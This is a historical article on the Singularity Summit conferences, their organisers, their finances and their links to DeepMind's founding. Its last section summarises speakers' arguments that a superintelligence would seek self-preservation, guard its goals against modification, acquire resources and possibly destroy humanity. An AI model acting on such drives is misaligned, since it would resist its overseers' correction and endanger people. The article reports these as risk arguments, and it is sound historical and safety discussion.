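# The Singularity Summit (2006–2012) and the founding of AGI companies

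## What was the Singularity Summit, and who was behind it?

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference on the future of technology, especially machines more intelligent than people. The Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, held it seven times between 2006 and 2012, first at Stanford University and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. A typical summit had about 25 speakers over two days and an audience above 800, according to MIRI's index of the talks, *Singularity Summit*.

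People still ask about the Summit largely because Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were on the 2010 programme, were then starting DeepMind. They met Peter Thiel through an introduction at a party around that year's event, and his venture firm became their first large investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it is now one of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. It is hard to judge how much the conference contributed to such companies without knowing its hosts' goals, which differed.

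### Three meanings of "singularity"

In physics, a singularity is a point, such as the centre of a black hole, where the known laws fail. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the term to technology in 1983. As the journalist Ronald Bailey summarised it in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* (2008), Vinge claimed that our models of the future fail when we try to foresee a world that contains minds smarter than ours.

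Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, used "singularity" for an event he predicted, whereas Vinge had used it for a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing power and other technologies, found that it was exponential, and extended the curves to arrive at a date of around 2045.

The third meaning is the oldest. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who did not use the word "singularity", imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, this machine would design a better one than people could, which would then design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument depends on how hard improvements are to find, not on a trend line. Progress keeps accelerating if each gain in ability makes the next easier to find, but it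 levels off if improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder and main thinker, gave a talk at the 2007 Summit to distinguish these "three major schools of thought", but the distinctions did not catch on. Between sessions of the same conference, Thiel told Bailey that the break might come from computers, enhanced human brains, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and he would not put a probability on any of them. He also said that if Moore's law (the doubling of the transistors on a chip roughly every two years) stopped tomorrow, hopes for AI might be deferred by centuries. That would be a bigger problem for Kurzweil's forecasts, which extrapolate from such trends, than for Good's argument, since a machine able to improve its own design might do so on the chips it already had.

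A few more terms recur in this history. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, unlike "narrow" AI, which does specific tasks such as playing chess or filtering spam. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as an engineering problem. He wrote that an AI's psychology would differ from a human's and that its designers would decide some of the differences. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought that term into use, spoke about AI as an existential risk at the first Summit.

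### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Many of the people behind the Summit had known one another for years by email. The Extropians were a circle of libertarian technology enthusiasts, most active in the 1990s, who hoped to escape ageing, death and the limits of the body. Max More, their leading figure, suggested to The Observer (1995) that people with brain implants and robot bodies would be like gods, and that privatising the air would deal with environmental problems. A member who joined the mailing list in the 1990s recalled in CryptoCoinsNews that people there discussed cryonics, life extension, space colonies, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, copying minds into computers, and the politics of cryptography. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *a double feature on the extropians*, prominent members included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson,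 the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI research.

MIRI's index lists eleven speakers for the 2006 Summit, not counting the welcoming remarks. Four of them (Bostrom, Drexler, More and Yudkowsky) came out of the Extropian circle. Hanson, also from that circle, spoke in 2009 and 2012.

Yudkowsky, who never attended college, was nineteen when the Singularitarian mailing list opened in March 1999. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), stated that members shared the aim of bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible" and barred general futurist debate because the list was only for practical efforts. That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), he asked the Extropians who had founded such institutes, how they had incorporated, and where they had found their first funders, adding that readers could guess why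 he wanted to know.

The funder was Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who had got to know Yudkowsky on the list. In July 2000 he, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings cited in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The organisation that later hosted the Summit therefore began with the aim of building AGI itself.

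By his own later account, Yudkowsky did not yet feel the caution that the word "Friendly" suggests. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructed the argument that had satisfied him in 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome has the same value, so that possibility cannot affect what we should do. We may therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if we cannot say what it is. Finding out is probably beyond human minds, so someone should build a superintelligence to do it. His answer to the objection that such a machine might kill everyone was that either killing everyone would be right or nothing is right, in which case nobody has grounds to object. He was also in a hurry because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology would arrive first.

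The flaw in the argument is his unwritten assumption that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence might know all about human morality without being motivated to follow it.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he described wondering whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the project, probably would, and it seemed wrong to take his money for work that might disregard his wish to live. Yudkowsky set out to design a fallback morality for the AI. He expected a small repair, but found that he had to think in detail about how to write any morality into a program at all. The 2001 paper on Friendly AI followed. The larger reversal came in late 2002, when he looked back at his earlier designs and concluded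 that, so far as they were coherent, building them would have been fatal. He decided, as he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code.

He gave this account of his change of mind six years later, and warned that he did not trust his memory of the 1997 argument. Other evidence supports the outline, though. The 1999 mailing-list notice confirms his early haste, and in 2003 the institute cancelled the programming language for AI that it had launched in 2001. He still wanted to build AGI. In April 2003 he told supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book on rationality. But he now put safety before construction, which meant the institute would have no product to show for years and would need talent and donors in the meantime.

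According to Timelines, the institute began to seek a wider audience. It appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004, sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's yearly conferences in 2004 and 2005, and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

### Thiel, Kurzweil and the question of who founded the Summit

Yudkowsky met Thiel in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology nonprofit that Drexler had co-founded with Christine Peterson. Yudkowsky already knew that circle, and in May 2000 had rushed out a draft of his AI design in time for a Foresight gathering. Thiel had co-founded PayPal, was an early investor in Facebook and ran a hedge fund. From 20 December 2005 he matched gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, and the drive reached the full amount by February. He joined the institute's board of advisers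 on 13 February 2006. The first Summit opened at Stanford on 13 May. Thiel, later joined by his foundation, remained an important funder until 2015.

Thiel told Bailey in 2007 that he wanted to fund work that markets would not, because its benefits are spread over all of humanity and lie twenty to forty years off, too far for a company to wait. He thought governments and universities left such work alone, perhaps because it was "too unconventional". He called the Singularity Institute a great example, and radical life extension another. The size of his grants suggests that life extension was his higher priority at the time. In 2006 he pledged a matching grant of $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which works against ageing. This was 35 times the limit on his first matching grant to the Singularity Institute.

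Thiel did not share Yudkowsky's fears, or not in the same form. When Bailey raised the proposal of Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous, Thiel dismissed it. He argued that if decent people abstain, others will build the same things with worse intentions, and only a totalitarian world state could stop them. He thought the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". A year later Yudkowsky responded to a similar argument, that a project which slows down for safety will lose to one that does not. He admitted he had used it himself, but answered that being the best available project does not protect against a fatal mistake, because the problem is just as hard no matter who else is working on it. The summit's host and its best-known backer therefore disagreed from the start about whether moving faster would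 reduce the danger.

The disagreement did little harm for some years. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel and Yudkowsky shared a panel at the 2009 Summit, where each explained how he had come to want to save the world. In September 2025, Thiel told a lecture audience that the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo found this funny because Thiel is at least partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career.

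Thiel contributed money to the first Summit, and Kurzweil attracted public interest. His book *The Singularity Is Near*, published in September 2005, became a bestseller and introduced the idea to people who had never heard of the Extropians. Eight months later he was the obvious draw at Stanford, where he spoke on whether the change would be sudden or gradual and then returned for a follow-up. His fame also created a problem for the hosts, because outsiders assumed the whole enterprise was his. A journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and later wrote about him in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, admitted that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

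Accounts differ on who founded the conference. Some name Kurzweil and Thiel, and others add Yudkowsky. MIRI lists itself, Kurzweil and Thiel. Timelines credits the institute under Emerson's leadership and treats Thiel as a donor whom Emerson recruited. These accounts may all be true of different contributions, and the institute's own list is probably the fairest short answer. The question matters for tracing influence because Thiel met DeepMind's founders through the Summit. If the Summit was his creation, that meeting looks like ordinary investor networking, but if it was the institute's, a charity worried about AI unintentionally helped to finance an AI company. The second description fits the dates better, because the institute had existed for almost six years, and had been sponsoring other people's conferences for two, before it held one with Thiel's backing.

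### AGI as an unfashionable subject

In 2006, researchers who wanted to talk about building a general intelligence had few respectable places to do it, and the Summit gave them one. As Yudkowsky described it in 2008, a researcher could either claim to know how to build AGI and look for funding, or work on narrow AI on the grounds that nobody knew how to build AGI. There was no recognised position for someone who meant to build AGI, did not yet know how, and was trying to find out. Anyone who admitted this lost standing at once, even among fellow enthusiasts.

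Yudkowsky had a motive to think the field closed-minded, so his claim needs other support. Thiel's remark about universities offers some, though he too was an outsider. The standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is better evidence. Norvig spoke at the Summit in September 2007, but the book did not mention Friendly AI until its third edition, in December 2009, nine years after the institute opened.

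Established researchers spoke at the early Summits, including Sebastian Thrun in 2006 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007. Their presence shows that they considered the event acceptable to attend, but it is weak evidence of interest in AGI as a research programme. Thrun talked about self-driving cars, and Brooks called the singularity "a period not an event". The detailed plans for general intelligence came mostly from people outside university departments, such as Ben Goertzel, who in his 2007 talk promised a positive singularity in nine years "if we really, really try". The Singularity Institute made him its director of research that year.

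Some of the scorn was for Yudkowsky's method rather than for AGI itself. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* called his approach "batty as hell" but added that the idea of AGI was not. The reader objected to the notion that one could think very hard, solve the problem on paper and only then build the machine. In this reader's view, academic AI researchers ignored the institute because its method was vague and produced nothing anyone could test, not because its goal was too radical.

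Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made the same complaint in a friendlier way in a comment on the same essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good. Legg was arguing with the Singularity Institute's founder, publicly and by name, well before he spoke at its summit.

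## How were the Summits run, who came, and why did they end?

By August 2010, when Shane Legg spoke there, the Summit had changed from a free one-day meeting on a university campus into a two-day hotel conference that depended on ticket sales.

| Date | Place | Attendance | Among the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | – | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Douglas Hofstadter (cognitive scientist) |
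| 8–9 September 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | – | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Ben Goertzel, Peter Thiel |
| 25 October 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | – | Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil, Justin Rattner (Intel's technology chief) |
| 3–4 October 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | over 800 | David Chalmers (philosopher), Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber (AI researchers), Thiel |
| 14–15 August 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | about 1,000 | Demis Hassabis, Legg, Kurzweil, Terry Sejnowski (neuroscientist) |
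| 15–16 October 2011 | 92nd Street Y, New York | – | Thiel, Stephen Wolfram (creator of Mathematica), Jaan Tallinn (co-founder of Skype) |
| 13–14 October 2012 | Masonic Center, San Francisco | over 800 expected | Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman (psychologists), Kurzweil, Norvig |

The attendance figures are rough, and the organisers supplied some of them. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a Forbes article, put the 2009 audience at more than 800. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the usual attendance as about 1,000. That figure probably describes the 2010 Summit, reputedly the largest up to then according to *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's accounts that an unaffiliated reader posted on the forum LessWrong. The Kurzweil Library's advance notice, *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), again promised more than 800, so the live audience had perhaps stopped growing.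 *SIAI* estimated that recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people.

### How much of the programme was about AI?

The first two Summits were mainly about machine intelligence, but later ones covered mostly other subjects.

The tally below counts every titled talk once and leaves out welcomes, panels, debates, interviews and question sessions. Each talk is listed under its main subject, judged from its title, or from the speaker's field where the title is vague. Talks about the singularity in general count as AGI, and talks on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's working structure into a computer, count as brain science. The titles for 2006 to 2011 come from the LessWrong index *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. The 2012 programme and three earlier talks missing from the LessWrong list come from MIRI's index.

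| Year | AGI and the singularity | Narrower AI and robotics | Brain, mind and biology | Economics and forecasting | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2007 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| 2008 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 2009 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 26 |
| 2010 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 2011 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 23 |
| 2012 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
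| All | 44 | 10 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 126 |

In 2006 and 2007, 20 of the 30 talks were about AGI or the singularity. From 2008 on, 24 of 96 were, and including talks on narrower AI and robotics raises that share only to a third. The rest included talks on personal genomics, mice that regrow tissue, the history of Bayes' theorem and the future of energy.

Some of these assignments are debatable. Robin Hanson's 2012 talk on a society of emulated minds counts here as economics, though he was describing a world run by a kind of AI. J. Storrs Hall's 2007 revision of Asimov's laws of robotics counts as AGI, though it could also count as robotics. Both indexes are also incomplete. They omit a 2009 talk by Ned Seeman on DNA as a building material, which a blogger who attended described. But the drop after 2007 is too large for a few such cases to explain.

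The programme broadened the same year the institute began charging for admission. A paying public probably wanted more variety than enthusiasts did, and speakers on medicine or robots could draw people who had never heard of Friendly AI. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The 2010 Summit had a broad programme, with eight talks on brain science and biology and six on AGI, two of them by Hassabis and Legg. Anyone in the audience hoping to meet people who meant to build a general intelligence therefore had few speakers to choose from.

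### Organisers and speakers

Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, and Thiel opened the first two Summits together. Michael Vassar, the institute's president from 2009, gave that year's introduction and was the person most responsible for the conference's growth into its larger form. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credited him with building it into a "valuable cultural asset" and with nearly doubling the institute's budget between 2009 and 2011. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, organised the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012. Vassar left for the company Panacea Research about a year before the last Summit's accounts were closed. Luke Muehlhauser, who began running the institute late in 2011, spoke at the 2012 Summit on the promise and peril of the singularity.

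How the organisers picked speakers has to be inferred from the programmes. Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits and Yudkowsky at five. Goertzel spoke every year from 2007 to 2010, and the institute's researcher Anna Salamon gave two talks in 2009. The organisers supplemented this core with well-known people who had little to do with the institute, such as the sceptic James Randi and the economist Tyler Cowen. They also invited opponents, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who spoke at the first Summit under the title "Being good enough", and the science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil in 2008.

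Thiel is listed on the programmes for 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011, but not on the one for 2010, the year he met DeepMind's founders.

Well-known speakers at the Summit did not necessarily support the institute's views. In a February 2011 interview, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told the institute's staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. According to the notes that Karnofsky (2011) published, the staff replied by naming Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest endorsers. Both were wealthy technologists and donors, but neither was an AI researcher, which tended to support Karnofsky's point.

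An invitation could still begin a longer relationship. MIRI's newsletter listed Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark as academics whom Vassar had cultivated. Chalmers and Marcus spoke at the 2009 Summit and Tegmark at the 2011 one. Chalmers went on to write two papers that introduced the singularity to mainstream philosophers, Marcus began writing about AI safety for general magazines, and Tegmark included a section on the singularity in a book. It is hard to say how much of their later interest came from speaking at a Summit and how much from knowing Vassar.

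### The audience, and where people met

A weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009. Before the 2011 Summit, when tickets were offered at $485, followers of the institute complained online that fan conventions charged under $100. They were told that the Summit still had little corporate sponsorship and few paid exhibition booths to bring the price down.

Those prices suited people with professional reasons to come. At lunch on the first day in 2009, Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London for the weekend. They told her that the singularity was vital to their work on long-term investments. After a talk on self-driving cars, an insurance agent in the audience asked what would happen to collision insurance if nobody died in accidents any more. Thiel, David Rose and Mark Gorenberg also spoke that year on a panel of venture capitalists. Investors were therefore in the audience and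 on stage a year before DeepMind's founders spoke at the Summit.

The fullest account of the crowd comes from *Singularity Summit 2009*, by the science blogger Razib Khan. He saw substantial minorities of specialists and of people with no technical background in the 2009 audience, but the largest group was technically minded people who did not work in the fields under discussion. When the engineer Itamar Arel argued that AGI might be about ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed with him.

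Academic computer scientists were largely absent. Myers asked Ariel Rabkin, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, what his colleagues thought of the singularity. Rabkin answered that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned it. This is only one student's account, but it is consistent with the low standing of AGI at the time.

Khan admitted that he went to the Summit mostly to socialise, and he judged from the number of people always lounging in the coffee room that many others did too. He had drinks one night with a member of the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's laboratory, then heard Boyden speak the next day. He missed an eight o'clock talk after four hours' sleep. He expected the contacts he had made in bars after the talks to stay with him more than the talks themselves.

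The institute valued this side of the event, and its 2011 plan described the organisation as a "networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors". DeepMind's founders were introduced to Thiel at a party at his house rather than in the conference hall. Such meetings leave few records unless someone involved later becomes famous, so the known contacts are probably a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

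Some visitors came to evaluate the institute itself. In June 2010, Karnofsky announced on the GiveWell blog that he would attend that year's Summit and encouraged interested readers to do the same. He thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He could not say that its chance of success was above any particular threshold, however low.

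Other followers found a community that stayed active between conferences. In 2006 and 2007, Vassar started a New York group that became the rationalist community's largest outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Three of its early members, including Willey, later joined the institute's staff. From 2009 the Summit alternated between New York and the Bay Area, where the institute had the most followers who could attend and help.

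### Did the Summit raise money or consume it?

Donors paid for the first Summit, held at Stanford. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article, lists the event, full-time staff and another research fellow among the purposes of the fundraising drive in which Thiel matched donations.

Admission remained free until 2008, according to *SIAI*. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. The accounts already show some conference income for that year, but donations kept the institute going. Thiel gave $125,000 that year, Robert Zahra gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

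Once the institute charged for tickets, the Summit's income kept pace with its rising costs. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same examination, found the Summit "roughly breaking even", and the finished version reported that it first made a surplus in 2010. The institute's staff also told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the event was "(slightly) revenue-positive".

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the tax filings that give the institute's wider accounts from 2010. Up to 2009, all of the institute's programme income (what a charity earns from its activities) came from the Summit.

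| Year | Programme income | Donations | Sales of assets | Total revenue | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $159,000 | $756,000 | 0 | $915,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $282,000 | $664,000 | 0 | $946,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $295,000 | $1,006,000 | $332,000 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,000 | $1,329,000 | $366,000 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 |

In 2011 and 2012 the first column may include fees from the institute's new courses on rationality, which it spun off as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The column reached up to 30 per cent of revenue in a year, and most of it must still be Summit money. Few people can have paid full price in 2010, when an audience of about 1,000 brought in $159,000, or roughly $160 each. A weekend ticket had cost $498 the year before.

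So the Summit roughly broke even and did not finance the institute's research. Even the slight surplus may be overstated. Willey, who organised the event from 2010, earned about $50,000 a year from the institute, and charging much of her salary to the conference could have turned the surplus into a loss. The fundraising section of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) adds that some supporters bought tickets instead of donating, or gave less because they had bought one.

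The Summits may also have raised money indirectly by attracting future donors, though they seem to have attracted fewer large donors than Yudkowsky's blog posts did. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and about 35 people replied. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, four through his Harry Potter fan fiction about scientific reasoning, and about ten through all other routes, including the Summit. The survey took place after the last Summit and covered only people who were still giving, so it could have missed donors who came through the conference and later stopped.

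The institute was small enough that a single event could affect it more than the conference's profit or loss for the year. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of its receipts that year and more than the whole 2007 Summit had cost. It pressed criminal charges, and board members began to review its bank transactions every month.

### Thiel's donations

Thiel's gifts were much larger than the Summit's surpluses. After the matching gift in 2006, he gave $125,000 in 2007, $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview, and another $250,000 in the twelve months from March 2013. By the winter of 2018 his foundation had given $1.6 million in all, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. That is more than twice the institute's total programme income for 2010 to 2012, before subtracting the Summits' costs.

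The institute relied most heavily on Thiel's money around the time it hosted DeepMind's founders. Its staff told Karnofsky that the institute had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, so Thiel's $250,000 was between a third and a half of its income. By 2013 the same sum was about 15 per cent of its income. Jed McCaleb, who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency, gave $500,000 in XRP that year, and Tallinn gave $100,000.

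Ticket sales covered most of the cost of the 2010 Summit, but Thiel provided much of the funding for the organisation that ran it. The organisation's leaders therefore had good reason to stay in touch with him and to introduce him to people he might find interesting.

### The sale to Singularity University

Singularity University announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and the web domain singularity.org. Kurzweil had co-founded the organisation and was its chancellor. It ran courses for students and business leaders at a NASA research park in California. The Singularity Institute would find a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years.

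In its announcement, Singularity University (2012) gave commercial and educational reasons for the purchase. It wanted to widen what it offered and planned a larger Summit built around its own courses, with AI and robotics as one track beside energy, biotechnology, medicine, networks, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. This would have moved the Summit even further from AGI than it had already gone.

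Speaking for the institute, Muehlhauser said that the word "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that a new name would end the confusion between the two organisations. He said the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he told supporters that the institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers if it could pay them. His slogan was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, not to daily expenses.

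Singularity University initiated the sale by approaching the institute in late 2011, and negotiations began in mid-2012. The institute had already ranked research first among its priorities in August 2011, with the Summit fourth. But Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the institute would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through, and that it decided during the negotiations to cut back on outreach if they succeeded. The Summit ended because Singularity University wanted to buy it and the institute was already losing interest in conferences. The institute had just held what it considered its most professional Summit, so the event was not failing. MIRI's newsletter called the deal "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", using the start-up term for selling a company.

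Neither side's announcement gave a price, but the institute's tax filings allow a guess of roughly $330,000 to $700,000. The institute reported no asset sales in 2010 or 2011, then $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013. The filings, as summarised by ProPublica, do not name a buyer. The first amount most likely came from the Summit, since the deal closed that December and the institute owned little else worth selling. The second could be a later instalment, or could come partly from selling XRP that McCaleb had donated, since MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for some $227,000 by March 2014. The lower end of the range is therefore better supported.

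Either amount would be large compared with the small surpluses of earlier years. Without the $332,000, the institute would have run a deficit of about $12,000 in 2012. The institute seems to have earned more from selling the Summit than it ever did from running it.

The institute renamed itself MIRI early in 2013. There was no Summit that year, and a year after buying the conference, Singularity University had still not set a date for the next one. MIRI's spending fell by almost half as it stopped paying for the conference and the rationality courses. Muehlhauser estimated that its public talks in 2013, at places such as Stanford, Oxford and Facebook, drew between 15 and 50 people each.

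He did not much miss the larger halls. In MIRI's experience, people who come out of interest in future technology rarely go on to do anything useful about the dangers of superintelligence, whereas people who come to improve their own reasoning more often do. He based this on conversations with new donors and researchers, whom he asked how they had first made contact, and he judged audiences by how much they helped MIRI. People interested in future technology would have been useful in a different way to a company looking for investors.

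## What did speakers say about AGI and its dangers?

Summit audiences, which Muehlhauser later found unpromising, heard a detailed case that AGI could kill them, sometimes on the same day as they heard plans for building it. On 3 October 2009, Anna Salamon argued that almost any superintelligence would destroy humanity unless its designers took great care over its goals. A few talks later, Ben Goertzel presented a plan for developing AGI through virtual pets and robot children.

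### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

In 2006, Nick Bostrom spoke about disasters in general. According to the transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he compared risks by how many people they would affect, how badly, and how probable they are. His examples included a stolen car, which harms one person who then recovers, and a thinner ozone layer, which harms everyone but which humanity can live with. He put existential risks at the far corner of his chart, where the harm is permanent and affects every later generation.

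He thought the worst of these risks would come from new technology. Humanity has survived meteors and earthquakes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they probably won't wipe it out in the next hundred, but there is no such track record for nanotechnological weapons or superintelligence. He spent only a few sentences on AI itself. A badly programmed superintelligence might end human life suddenly, and a flawed one might leave humanity with a small fraction of what it could have achieved. One person might also take over after being copied into a computer and repeatedly enhanced.

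Bostrom quoted estimates of the total risk from all causes. The philosopher John Leslie had put it at 30 per cent over five centuries, the astronomer Martin Rees at 50 per cent over one, and Bostrom himself at 25 per cent. He admitted that the numbers were more or less "grabbed from a hat", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. But even a small probability was enough for his conclusion, because so much is at stake. He suspected that people neglect such risks partly because they respond poorly to scale. In one experiment, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He advised the philanthropists in the hall to remember this. He was much less sure what they should fund, since a plausible project might increase the risk, but he listed Friendly AI research among the candidates.

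Yudkowsky's talk at the same Summit dealt with how a superintelligence might arise. *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), a blog post about the video, describes his version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself by rewriting its own source code. In a short talk the year after the Summit, Yudkowsky (2007) called this probably the most important issue in the world. He described his own work as keeping an AI's goals stable while it modifies itself.

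Yudkowsky's 2007 Summit talk covered three schools of thought about the Singularity, associated with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. In the version MIRI (2007) published, each school has a modest core claim and a strong one, and the core claims are compatible but the strong ones conflict. For instance, Kurzweil's curves cannot be used to give precise dates if Vinge was right that the future after smarter minds is unpredictable. Yudkowsky sided with Good and compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away, and if it leads to fewer than one, the process dies out. A runaway process would go at the speed of transistors, so a curve drawn from human history could not be used to date what came next. Anne Corwin, an engineer who attended, reported in *More on the Singularity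 Summit 2007* that Yudkowsky ended by begging the audience, "for the love of cute kittens", to define "Singularity" if they were going to use the word.

The next day, Stephen Omohundro gave the most careful argument about motives. He ran Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build self-improving AI, and sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. He thought that about 1,000 people attended that year, while Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the number at about 600.

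Omohundro's argument in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) starts from the fact that everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Inconsistent preferences waste these resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will burn fuel driving in circles. Evolution removes such faults only where animals run into them. He recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered a shiny bumper. A system that can rewrite itself could look for its faults in advance and remove them.

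Economists have known since the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s that an agent without such faults behaves as if it had a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and a set of probabilities. It picks the action with the highest expected score. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would approach this model whatever design they started from, and that nearly all of them would then develop the same four tendencies, which he called drives.

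- **Efficiency.** The system gets more done with the resources it has, by improving its code and eventually its hardware.
- **Self-preservation.** Its goals will probably go unmet if someone switches it off. It will also guard its utility function, since a future version with other goals would work against its present ones.
- **Acquisition.** More matter and energy help with almost any goal. You build a chess machine, Omohundro said, and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship".
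- **Creativity.** The system looks for new ways to raise its score. Omohundro hoped that music, love and poetry might come from this.

A programmer could counteract a drive only by giving the system a goal that outweighs it. Omohundro feared that the first three drives together would produce a system that looked to people like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He proposed choosing the utility function with great care, as one should choose a wish from a genie.

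The argument is weakest where it moves from the theorem to real machines. The theorem describes how a perfectly consistent agent would choose. It does not show that a real system would find it worthwhile to remove all its inconsistencies, or that its goals would concern the outside world, where extra resources help. In 2008, Mark Waser raised a different objection, arguing that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, so highly capable ones are less of a threat than Omohundro supposed.

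Salamon's 2009 talk combined these ideas into one argument. *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a listener's rough transcript of the talk, records four claims: intelligence can transform the world, an intelligence explosion may be sudden, an uncontrolled one would kill us, and a controlled one could save us. She did not appeal to Moore's law. She expected speed because people can copy software cheaply, test changes to a digital mind in minutes, and use each improvement to find the next. If the first AI ran on an ordinary computer, there could soon be billions of copies.

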